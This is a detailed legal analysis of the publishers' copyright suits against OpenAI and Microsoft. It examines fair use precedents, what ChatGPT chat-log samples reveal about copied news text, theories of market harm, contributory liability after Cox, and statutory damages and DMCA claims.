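OpenAI relies heavily on two decisions from California in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. The authors had not claimed that any copy of their books reached Claude's users, and the judge indicated that they would have had a different case if infringing text had. (He did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement.)

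In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's Llama models produced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even when given prompts designed to make them recite it. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that this was too little to harm the market for the books. He ruled for Meta, partly because the plaintiffs had offered so little evidence of any other harm.

OpenAI can present the ChatGPT logs as similar to that record, since the longest copied news passage that either side's experts found in them was 43 words long. The publishers' deliberate extraction tests are harder for OpenAI to use this way, because it has published only an average from them and not the longest passage. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times argues both California cases differ from its own because those plaintiffs did not show that AI outputs competed with their works. To make that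 argument convincing, the Times needs evidence that people use the chatbots instead of its journalism, such as Microsoft's click data, rather than counts of copied text.

The publishers can find more help in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where Ross lost even though its product gave users no infringing text. Ross trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Ross's users saw court opinions, not the headnotes. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that the training was not fair use, because Ross had meant to compete with Westlaw. It was the first US decision on fair use and AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

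On appeal, Ross asked the Third Circuit whether fair use protected training for a tool that "produced only non-infringing outputs", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. At the June 2026 hearing, the judges seemed doubtful that a system with the same function as the original could qualify as fair use, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The court ruled on 29 September. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI told Judge Stein in October that its own case is distinguishable from Ross's. This suggests that the ruling did not favour Ross.

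A Third Circuit ruling does not bind a New York court, and the products differ greatly. Ross's tool did not generate text and served the same single purpose as Westlaw, while ChatGPT writes new text for many purposes. But Judge Bibas's ruling weakens the argument that logs showing almost no copying are enough by themselves to establish fair use. If a judge decides that OpenAI built a rival to the newspapers, finding only 24 copied passages in 20 million chats would not resolve that concern.

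### Why 4.4% and 16% are not alike

OpenAI argues that its models reveal less of the publishers' works than Google revealed of the books in *Google Books*, a case Google won. The publishers' experts recovered less than 4.4% of an article on average, while researchers for the authors who sued Google recovered 16% of a book, but the two figures measure different things.

| | Google Books: 16% | OpenAI: under 4.4% |
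|---|---|---|
| What the percentage describes | The most text that repeated searches recovered from a book | The average recovered from articles that yielded any text |
| Who could obtain the text | Anyone using Google's public website | Experts using non-public models and special API settings |
| What limited the text | Fixed rules about what Google displayed | What the model had memorised and what its safeguards let through |
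| Length in an example | 16,000 words of a 100,000-word book | 44 words of a 1,000-word article |

An average can hide a few very large results. If the recovered share was 2% for each of 95 articles and 50% for each of another five, the average would be 4.4%. Half of a newspaper article might well be enough to replace it. The authors' researchers could not have obtained half a book from Google in readable form. The website showed pieces of about an eighth of a page and permanently hid part of every page and all of one page in ten, so the 16% came in scattered fragments. OpenAI's public brief does not show whether the recovered parts of an article were scattered or continuous.

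The researchers in the Google case also put a great deal of work into searching, while the publishers' tests averaged only about 25 prompts per article.

The comparison also leaves out facts that favour OpenAI. The experts recovered nothing from more than 97% of the works they tested, and they used tools that ordinary users did not have. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that courts should judge whether training is transformative by outputs "under realistic conditions". Sag, a law professor at Emory University, filed in support of neither side, but Rijo reports that OpenAI quoted his brief, along with 19 others, in support of its position. If Judge Stein accepts Sag's argument, the chat logs will matter more than either percentage.

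A single Google extract is a better comparison. It was about three lines long, perhaps 35 or 40 words, which is about as long as the longest copied passages in the ChatGPT logs. Google showed such extracts to everyone who searched, while ChatGPT produced its passages in roughly one conversation in a million. On word-for-word copying, this comparison gives OpenAI a stronger argument than the 4.4% figure it uses.

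But 40 words can be worth more in a news story than in a book. Google switched off extracts for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems because one extract might give readers everything they wanted. Newspapers often put the main news in the first sentence, which is all many readers want.

### Whether losing readers to bare facts counts as harm

Even when a short answer satisfies the reader, the publisher's loss may not count in copyright law. In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin D. Roosevelt caught polio. If a Google extract gives the year as 1921, the student may not buy the biography it came from. The author loses a sale, but the student took only a fact that anyone may use. The court said such losses would "generally occur only in relation to interests that are not protected".

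OpenAI says this defeats the publishers' theory of harm. If someone who would have opened the Times learns from ChatGPT when a hurricane will reach land, the Times loses a visit, but it has no exclusive right to that fact. On this view, proof that ChatGPT had taken a tenth of the publishers' readers would not matter if those readers went to ChatGPT for facts.

The publishers could argue that their situation is different. The court wrote "generally", and its example concerned one date from a whole book. ChatGPT can present most of the facts in an article as a finished account and then answer follow-up questions. It may also keep the reporter's emphasis and explanation, which are harder to separate from the writing than a date is. But besides lost visits, the publishers would also need to show how often the replies that drew readers away copied protected writing.

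Judge Stein's rulings on summaries show where that line may fall. In the April 2025 opinion on shared facts that OpenAI cites, he found that the summaries of news articles before him did not infringe. In October, he refused to dismiss the book authors' claim over ChatGPT's outputs. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that OpenAI had asked him to treat summaries of novels like the news summaries. According to Particle.news' *Judge Lets Authors' Download and Output Claims Proceed Against OpenAI*, he held that a reasonable jury could find the outputs substantially similar, citing summaries and an outline for a sequel to George R.R. Martin's books.

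The rulings are consistent because a novelist invents the plot and characters, so even a summary in new words can take protected material, while a reporter does not invent a council vote. Much of what newspapers publish falls between the two. A restaurant review, for example, contains the critic's own judgments and jokes as well as facts such as the address and prices. Both rulings came before Judge Stein had considered the evidence from the logs, and neither decided fair use.

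OpenAI also cites *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), in which the Second Circuit repeated that anyone may retell the facts in a news report. Comline sold short English versions of Japanese business articles. The court still found that most of the versions it examined infringed because they followed the originals too closely, and it rejected Comline's fair use defense. The publishers could use this case if the logs contain many such paraphrases, but the experts' public counts cover only copied text.

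Those counts are too small to prove market harm on their own. The Second Circuit requires a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market for the work. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copied passages, or one for every 900 of the publishers' asserted works. The publishers would probably lose few sales even from a hundred times as many short passages.

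### Harm from a flood of machine-written news

In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria suggested another kind of market harm, which he called market dilution. If people can use AI to produce endless competing works, those works may reduce human writers' sales even if none copies a particular book. He thought market dilution could often defeat a fair use defence, but the authors suing Meta had hardly raised the issue, so it did not help them.

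The news publishers have tried to supply the missing evidence. PPC Land reports that they quote Judge Chhabria's remark that news articles may be more vulnerable to this kind of competition than other works. They calculate from OpenAI's prices that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. They cite Prism News, which they say has four employees and runs 200 AI-generated publications that pose as local newsrooms and hobby sites.

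The price shows how easily someone could flood the market, but not how many readers or advertisers have left the publishers for such sites. The logs can't show that either, because anyone producing articles by the million would probably use the API, which the sample of 20 million consumer chats does not cover. A search of those chats might find people manually generating a few fake news stories, but it would miss the kind of automated business the publishers describe.

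The publishers also have to connect the flood of stories to the copying of their articles, which is awkward because they say elsewhere that the models did not need those articles to generalise. If OpenAI could have built much the same model without the articles, Prism News could have published much the same stories. The publishers could answer that a model can learn language from other text but needs journalism to write convincing news. It is unclear whether any of the experts tested this.

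The US government rejects the theory. Its lawyers say that an output that isn't substantially similar to a protected work cannot cause the kind of harm that counts against fair use. They point out that Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. They argue that, by Judge Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway for everything she later published. The comparison ignores scale, which was Judge Chhabria's main concern, since one novelist cannot flood a market. The government's better point is that Judge Chhabria admitted the theory had never made a difference in a case before.

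Judge Alsup had also dismissed the idea of market dilution in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing works. The US Copyright Office endorsed a similar idea in a May 2025 report, but Judge Stein does not have to follow the report or either California judge. In October 2026, Judge Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI accused its author of not disclosing a conflict of interest over funding. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the study's author denies the accusation, although the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to strike the study. Without it, the dilution argument has less evidence for books, and the publishers' public evidence for news is still mostly about cost.

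### Lost licence fees

The publishers can also argue that OpenAI deprived them of payment for the articles themselves. PPC Land reports that the Times has sued three AI companies while licensing its work to a fourth. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit held that Texaco's photocopying of journal articles was not fair use, partly because publishers had a workable system for selling permission to copy.

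Several publishing groups support this argument, including the Association of American Publishers and CCC, the licensing body whose system the court relied on in *Texaco*. Albanese quotes them telling Judge Stein that fair use should not excuse mass copying where licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". Sag considers internet-scale licensing impossible and argues that copyright owners have no right to control a market for transformative uses. The government takes no position on whether licensing could work, but fears that the fees would favour the largest technology companies and older news organisations.

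The chat logs are of little use on training licences, because they cannot show what OpenAI would have paid for an archive. They are more useful on licences for grounding, which let a chatbot base its answers on articles it retrieves. A log in which a user asks for the day's news and gets an answer based on a new article shows demand for something publishers already sell to AI companies. The government notes that publishers can sell access to paywalled and current material even if training is fair use.

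Outside groups have divided along much the same lines. Of the 52 briefs filed by the 30 October deadline, Albanese counts 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight for neither. Hendrix lists ProPublica, the News/Media Alliance, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the former Google news executive Jim Albrecht among those supporting the plaintiffs. The totals show how many industries care about the result, but they have no legal weight. The briefs address the law and add no evidence from the logs.

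### Whether Browse should be judged like training

OpenAI defends Browse with many of the same arguments it uses for training. It says the system copies text internally, extracts facts that nobody owns and writes something new. It compares this to *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade, a games company, had copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console, and its customers never saw the copied code. A California-based appeals court allowed the copying.

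The Wikimedia Foundation accepts that training is probably fair use but argues that Browse is not. It wants chatbots that reuse Wikipedia's text to credit the source and keep the same open licence (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). It also argues that scraping a page should not count as a separate "use" in copyright law, which conflicts with the publishers' effort to hold OpenAI liable for acquiring their articles. The foundation warned that an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten the open web (Bonk, 2026, *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI*).

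There are good reasons to judge Browse separately from training. During training, one article among billions slightly adjusts a model's parameters, and usually nobody can tell which later answers it influenced. Browse picks an article because it seems to answer a user's question, then uses it within seconds to respond to that user. This use is much closer to the newspaper's purpose in publishing the article.

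Some differences favour OpenAI. Training used whole articles, while Browse, by OpenAI's account, usually worked from short extracts, and it links to its sources.

The closest precedent is *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, a 2013 New York decision that also matters to OpenAI's claim of an implied licence. Meltwater sent its customers short extracts from news stories, usually including the opening. The court rejected its fair use defence, finding that the service supplied the Associated Press's reporting for the same purpose as the original. OpenAI can distinguish the case because Meltwater's customers received copied sentences, while ChatGPT usually writes its own. The publishers would reply that a complete summary gives readers even less reason to visit the source than an extract does.

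The logs therefore matter more for Browse than for training. If they show answers that state only the time of a storm, *Google Books* gives OpenAI a strong defence. Answers that repeat a story's opening, or closely follow the whole story, would look more like Meltwater's service or Comline's abstracts. An expert can test this by comparing each answer with the pages it drew on, if the records identify those pages.

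Judge Stein may first examine such evidence for Copilot, because the publishers seek judgment on grounding only against Microsoft for now. The 59,545 Copilot conversations in which their expert found matching text don't show how much protected writing users received, because many of the matches may be no longer than a headline. The ChatGPT evidence is weaker still, because the publishers say that OpenAI's replacements left too few web-search chats in the sample. OpenAI has nevertheless asked Stein to decide now that Browse is fair use. He may be able to rule on training without resolving the dispute over missing chats, because experts for both sides found so little copying. He has more reason to wait on Browse until he decides whether the sample is reliable.

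## How the log evidence bears on liability for outputs and on damages

If Judge Stein rules that training was fair use, the chat logs will matter much more, because the publishers' remaining claims would concern grounding and replies. If he rules that it was not, the logs will add hardly any articles to those OpenAI owes damages for, though they could still affect how much it pays for each one.

### Who made the copy

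When ChatGPT gives a user three paragraphs of a newspaper article, the publisher could claim either that OpenAI made the copy itself, which is direct infringement, or that the user made it and OpenAI helped in a way the law forbids, which is contributory infringement.

The New York Times accuses OpenAI of direct infringement through ChatGPT's replies, and Microsoft of the same through its own chatbot. A direct infringer is liable even if it did not know it was copying. The Times must prove that a reply copied protected wording from an article the paper owns, and copied enough of it to infringe. The 43-word passage in the logs may be too short, though length alone is not decisive. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted about 300 words of Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, partly because those words were among the most important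 in the book.

OpenAI could also argue that the user made the copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that cable customers who recorded programmes on the company's remote servers made those copies themselves. A user who types the opening of an article and tells ChatGPT to continue is in a somewhat similar position, although OpenAI chose the training text and its model composes the reply, while the cable system recorded a programme the customer had chosen. OpenAI's September brief against the publishers does not cite the case.

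The logs could help settle who is responsible for a copied output because they include the prompts. If a user asked a general question about taxi loans and received a paragraph from a reporter's article, the user did not choose to copy anything, and OpenAI is the obvious infringer. If the user demanded the article's text, OpenAI has a better argument that the user is responsible. OpenAI's public brief does not describe the prompts behind the 24 copied passages.

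### The claim that OpenAI helped its users infringe

The publishers originally argued that even if a court decided that users made the copies, OpenAI and Microsoft should be liable for contributing. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025), which Judge Stein issued in April, let that claim proceed. Under the law at the time, the publishers had to show that users infringed, that the companies knew or had reason to know about it, and that the companies materially contributed to it.

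OpenAI and Microsoft objected that the publishers had not identified any infringing user. They cited *Matthew Bender v. West Publishing* (1998), in which West accused a CD-ROM maker of helping customers copy its arrangement of court opinions but could name no one who had done so except its own lawyer. Judge Stein found the publishers' case stronger than West's because they had more than 100 pages of examples and pointed to "widely publicized" reports of users obtaining copyrighted text. Those examples came from the Times's own testing, however, so at trial the publishers would have needed real users, and the logs were the obvious place to find them.

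In December 2025, Judge Stein also refused to dismiss Ziff Davis's contributory claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025) warned that the Supreme Court might soon reject the legal standard he had used. The Court later rejected that standard.

The Supreme Court case *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* concerned an internet provider whose customers pirated music. Sony and other copyright owners argued that Cox had done too little to police those customers. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, the trial court awarded the copyright owners $1 billion in statutory damages. On 25 March 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Cox, though SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a separate opinion, joined by Justice Ketanji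 Brown Jackson.

The Court held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement through specific acts, such as advertising, or that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

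The ChatGPT logs would have hurt the publishers under this test. When experts for both sides find only a few dozen copied passages in 20 million conversations, the publishers could not plausibly argue that ChatGPT has no substantial lawful use. The logs are also poor evidence that OpenAI encouraged infringement, because they record what users typed, not how OpenAI promoted its product.

OpenAI asked for judgment on the claim about users in June. The New York Times gave up that claim in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). It asked instead to revise a separate claim that Microsoft had contributed to OpenAI's own infringement, so it could argue that Microsoft had encouraged the copying and built tools for it. Most of the supporting evidence is redacted in the public version.

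### The orders of 6 August 2026

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes two of Judge Stein's orders. In the first, he dismissed the contributory claims about users "with prejudice", so the publishers cannot bring them again. He also dismissed the trademark claims of the Times and the Daily News group with prejudice, and refused to let them add the new theories against Microsoft.

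Microsoft (2026) quotes his reasons in a later brief. *Cox* had abolished one theory of contributory liability but left the other two unchanged, so the publishers could have used those from the start. Letting them switch now "would require reopening discovery into Microsoft's intent". The Times and the Daily News group then dropped their remaining contributory claims against Microsoft. The book authors kept their contributory claim, and Microsoft has asked Judge Stein to dismiss it.

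The second order treated Ziff Davis slightly differently. Judge Stein dismissed its active contributory claim with prejudice but dismissed without prejudice the parts he had put on hold, which concern newer models such as o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ziff Davis could therefore try again over those models if it found evidence that OpenAI encouraged infringement. It would need newer logs to show what users received from them, because the sample of 20 million logs ends in November 2024, before OpenAI released most of those models.

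| Claim | Where it stands | What the logs could add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI infringed through ChatGPT's replies | Open, but the publishers are not yet seeking a ruling | The copied text, the prompt and the date |
| OpenAI infringed by training on articles | Both sides want judgment | Evidence for or against fair use |
| OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by users | Dismissed, though Ziff Davis may try again over newer models | Nothing at present |
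| Microsoft contributed to infringement by OpenAI | Dropped by the Times and the Daily News group | Nothing |
| OpenAI removed copyright notices | Both sides want rulings | Whether users could tell where copied text came from |

The publishers no longer have a fallback if a court holds that the user, not OpenAI, copied an article, so they would probably recover nothing from OpenAI for that reply. The Times also has a claim for vicarious infringement, which makes a party liable for copying that it controls and profits from. But as worded in June, that claim covers copying by OpenAI's companies, not by users.

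### One award for each work

A copyright owner can choose between statutory damages, which do not require proof of a loss, and its actual losses plus the infringer's profits. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The infringer owes one award per work regardless of the number of copies, so a publisher would receive a single award for an article even if ChatGPT repeated it to a thousand people.

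The table shows what this would mean for the 24 copied passages that OpenAI's expert found and the 6.3 million articles that the publishers' experts trace to the training data. It assumes that each passage came from a different article and that every article qualifies.

| Works | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $18,000 | $720,000 | $3.6 million |
| 6.3 million | $4.7 billion | $189 billion | $945 billion |

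The minimum for training is about 1,300 times the maximum for the log matches. The two amounts would not necessarily be added together. If OpenAI already owed an award for training on an article, it would not owe a second one for ChatGPT later repeating a sentence from that article.

If training was fair use, the publishers would want to claim for copying outside the sample as well. If each of the 12,000 or so copied passages projected for 10 billion conversations came from a different eligible article, statutory damages would range from $9 million to $1.8 billion. But statutory damages are awarded for particular works, and a projected rate does not identify them. The sanctions motion has the same weakness, because even if the court declared that ChatGPT copied articles systematically, the publishers would still need to show which ones.

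The publishers' deliberate extraction tests recovered text from far more articles. OpenAI could argue that the publishers' own experts requested that text, so ChatGPT's responses infringed nobody's rights. The tests are more useful for the Times's separate claim that the models themselves contain copies, which involves many of the same articles as the training claim.

The logs could increase the number of works eligible for damages, because Browse can copy articles published after a model's training ended. If OpenAI is found liable for that copying, each such article could bring a separate award, and the web-search chats that remain in the sample would help identify those articles.

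The logs could support a larger claim against Microsoft. If each of the 59,545 Copilot conversations with matching text involved a different eligible article, the minimum statutory damages would be about $45 million. The number of articles is probably much lower because many users ask about the same big stories. A 16-word match also may not infringe.

### Whether to count articles or issues

The Copyright Act treats all parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages. A newspaper issue is a compilation, so a defendant can argue that it owes only one award per issue, even if it copied every article. PPC Land reports that the publishers have asked Judge Stein to rule that each article qualifies for a separate award. OpenAI opposes this, according to PayAuthors.

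The dispute could change total damages for training by billions of dollars. The Times's six million asserted works are articles spanning 97 years, in which a daily newspaper publishes about 35,000 issues. At $750 per work, damages would be $4.5 billion if each article counts as a work, or about $26 million if each issue does. Articles that appeared only online would raise the second figure.

Each side can cite a Second Circuit decision for support. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the court allowed only one award per album, not one per song, because the copyright owners had issued the songs as albums. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), it allowed awards for individual songs that the record companies had also sold separately.

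The publishers have a good argument for web-era articles, because each has its own page and readers open them one at a time. The argument is harder to make for older articles. Two-thirds of the Times's asserted works appeared before 1981, and its website launched in 1996. The Times could answer that its online archive let readers open those articles individually by the time OpenAI copied them. CIR has a similar problem with *Mother Jones*, because it registered whole magazine issues as well as the articles in them.

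The 24 passages matched in the logs span a century of journalism and probably came from close to 24 different issues, so the publishers would receive about the same number of awards whether the court counts by article or by issue.

### Registration, ownership and age

An owner can claim statutory damages only if it registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of publication. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles. If OpenAI got half of the 6.3 million articles removed from the claim, the minimum statutory damages would fall to about $2.4 billion.

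The date that matters for registration may be when OpenAI first copied an article, rather than the date on a chat log. Suppose OpenAI first copied an article in 2020, the publisher registered it in 2021 and ChatGPT repeated part of it in 2024. The Second Circuit treats a series of similar infringements as beginning with the first, so OpenAI could argue that the publisher registered too late. The publisher would answer that training a model and showing text to a user are different acts.

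Newspapers may also not own the copyright in every story they print, because wire agencies and freelancers may keep theirs. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against the Times for putting freelancers' articles into electronic databases without their permission. Older articles may no longer be protected, because the copyright in an article published before 1964 lapsed after 28 years unless its owner renewed it.

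OpenAI also says that the Times and the Daily News group sued too late over the datasets behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Copyright owners have three years to sue from when they discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. OpenAI cited a November 2020 Times article, which reported that GPT-3 had analysed nearly a trillion words from the internet. In April 2025, Judge Stein found that the article was not enough to show that the newspaper knew OpenAI had copied its work, but he left open the possibility that other evidence could show this. Even if OpenAI proves that the Times knew, the newspaper could still claim for articles that OpenAI copied again for later models.

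### What could raise or lower each award

The difference between an ordinary minimum award and the maximum for wilful infringement is less than $4 million for 24 works, but with 6.3 million works, every extra dollar per article costs OpenAI $6.3 million. Evidence that affects the amount per article could therefore matter far more than evidence of another copied passage.

Infringement is wilful if the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. The logs are weak evidence that OpenAI wilfully infringed when training its models, because it trained GPT-3 in 2020 and the sample begins in December 2022. More useful internal records include the documents on Project Giraffe, which may show what OpenAI knew about regurgitation before it launched ChatGPT. In March 2026, Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal, according to Bloomberg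 Law.

For ChatGPT's replies, the dates in the logs are more helpful. They can show whether ChatGPT copied a passage before the Times complained to OpenAI in April 2023, as with one from that January, or after the newspaper had sued, as with one from 2024. OpenAI can point to its refusal training and its filter in response. The filter also shows that OpenAI knew of the problem, but trying to prevent copying makes the company less likely to look reckless.

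OpenAI can also argue that it honestly believed its copying was fair use. That is a fairly strong defence to wilfulness, because two federal judges in California have accepted fair use defences for training and the US government supports OpenAI's position.

*Bryant* lists other factors for setting an award, including the infringer's profits, the owner's lost revenue and the need to deter others. If the logs show that hardly anyone received copied text, OpenAI can ask a jury for an award near the minimum for any infringing replies.

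The list also includes whether the infringer cooperated in providing evidence of the value of what it copied. The publishers could therefore use the deleted chats and OpenAI's replacements to ask for higher awards, even if Judge Stein denies their sanctions motion.

The *Cox* verdict shows how large a jury's damages award can be. According to Bloomberg Law's case note (2026), the jury found wilful infringement of 10,017 works, so the $1 billion award came to nearly $100,000 per work. The publishers cannot rely on the verdict as precedent because the Supreme Court overturned the finding of liability behind it. A jury faced with millions of newspaper articles would probably award much less per work.

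### Actual losses and OpenAI's profits

The Times says OpenAI and Microsoft owe it "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages". To recover actual damages, it must connect its losses to the infringement. A few dozen copied passages can hardly have lost it many subscriptions. Evidence that chatbots take readers from news sites would help more, but the publishers would still have to separate readers lost to infringing replies from those who left because ChatGPT gave them bare facts.

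Lost licence fees are a more promising measure of damages. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the Second Circuit held that a copyright owner can recover the fair market price of the licence that the infringer should have bought. The Times says its licences earn it millions of dollars a year. If it could show that an AI company would pay one cent each time a chatbot used one of its articles, and that ChatGPT had used its articles 100 million times without permission, its lost fees would be $1 million.

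A sample suits this calculation better than it suits statutory damages, because an expert can use it to estimate how often ChatGPT used a publisher's eligible articles without identifying every conversation. The missing web-search chats could make the estimate much too low. Logs are little help in pricing a licence for training, because that price would depend on what OpenAI and its rivals have paid for other archives.

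The publishers can also seek profits that OpenAI made from the infringement, but *On Davis* limits this claim too. In that case, a clothing company's advertisement showed a designer's eyewear without permission. The court required the designer to start with revenue reasonably connected to the advertisement, not the company's total revenue. Once a copyright owner shows such revenue, the infringer must prove its costs and any part of the revenue that came from something other than the infringement.

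The Times's complaint says that in August 2023 OpenAI was on course for more than $1 billion in revenue over the next year. If the logs showed that 0.1% of conversations drew on the publishers' articles, OpenAI might attribute about $1 million of that revenue to those articles. The publishers could fairly object that training on their articles may have improved answers on other subjects, and that people may subscribe to ChatGPT because it can answer questions about the news, even if they rarely ask any. Neither side's public filings divide OpenAI's revenue this way.

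### The claim over removed copyright notices

Section 1202 of the DMCA protects "copyright management information", such as an article's title, its author's name and its copyright notice. The publishers say that OpenAI stripped this information from their articles while preparing the training data. In April 2025, Judge Stein let the Daily News group and CIR pursue the claim against OpenAI. He dismissed the Times's version but allowed the newspaper to try again, and its June 2026 complaint includes the claim again. He also dismissed the publishers' section 1202 claims against Microsoft.

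To win, the publishers must prove that OpenAI removed the information intentionally and had reasonable grounds to know that doing so would cause, help or hide copyright infringement. Statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, and the publishers do not need to have registered the articles. If removing the information from each of 6.3 million articles counted as a separate violation, the minimum would be nearly $16 billion, more than three times the minimum for copying them.

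OpenAI says the removal was a side effect of how its software extracts text from a web page's code. The software keeps the block of readable text and discards the rest, which may include the byline. The company relies on *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a 2026 Second Circuit decision about an image company that stripped hidden data from every picture uploaded to its site. The court ruled for Shutterstock because the company stripped the data mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal information. The comparison helps OpenAI if its software treated bylines like any other clutter. An internal message proposing to remove bylines so that users would not recognise the source would weaken that comparison.

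The logs bear on whether OpenAI hid infringement. The publishers argue that if OpenAI had left the bylines and notices in the training text, ChatGPT would have repeated them along with the articles, and users would have known whose work they were reading. OpenAI objects that the publishers' experts ran no experiment to test this. The experts could have trained two small models on the same articles, one with the bylines and one without, and compared the replies, although a small model might not behave like GPT-4.

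OpenAI's expert examined all 68 alleged cases of regurgitation and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them, or about 93%. OpenAI says the publishers' experts did not rebut this.

The finding makes it harder to argue that missing bylines misled many users, but how much harder depends on what the expert counted as obvious. Someone who asks for a Times article by its headline knows where the text comes from, while someone who recognises a famous phrase may not know which newspaper published it. Even users who know the source can't tell from that whether OpenAI had permission to supply the text.

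The finding has little bearing on the publishers' other argument, that removing the notices helped OpenAI train its models. That argument depends on whether training was infringement. If Judge Stein rules that training was fair use, the publishers will have to rely mainly on the claim that OpenAI hid infringing replies, and by OpenAI's count only five of the 68 conversations could support that claim.
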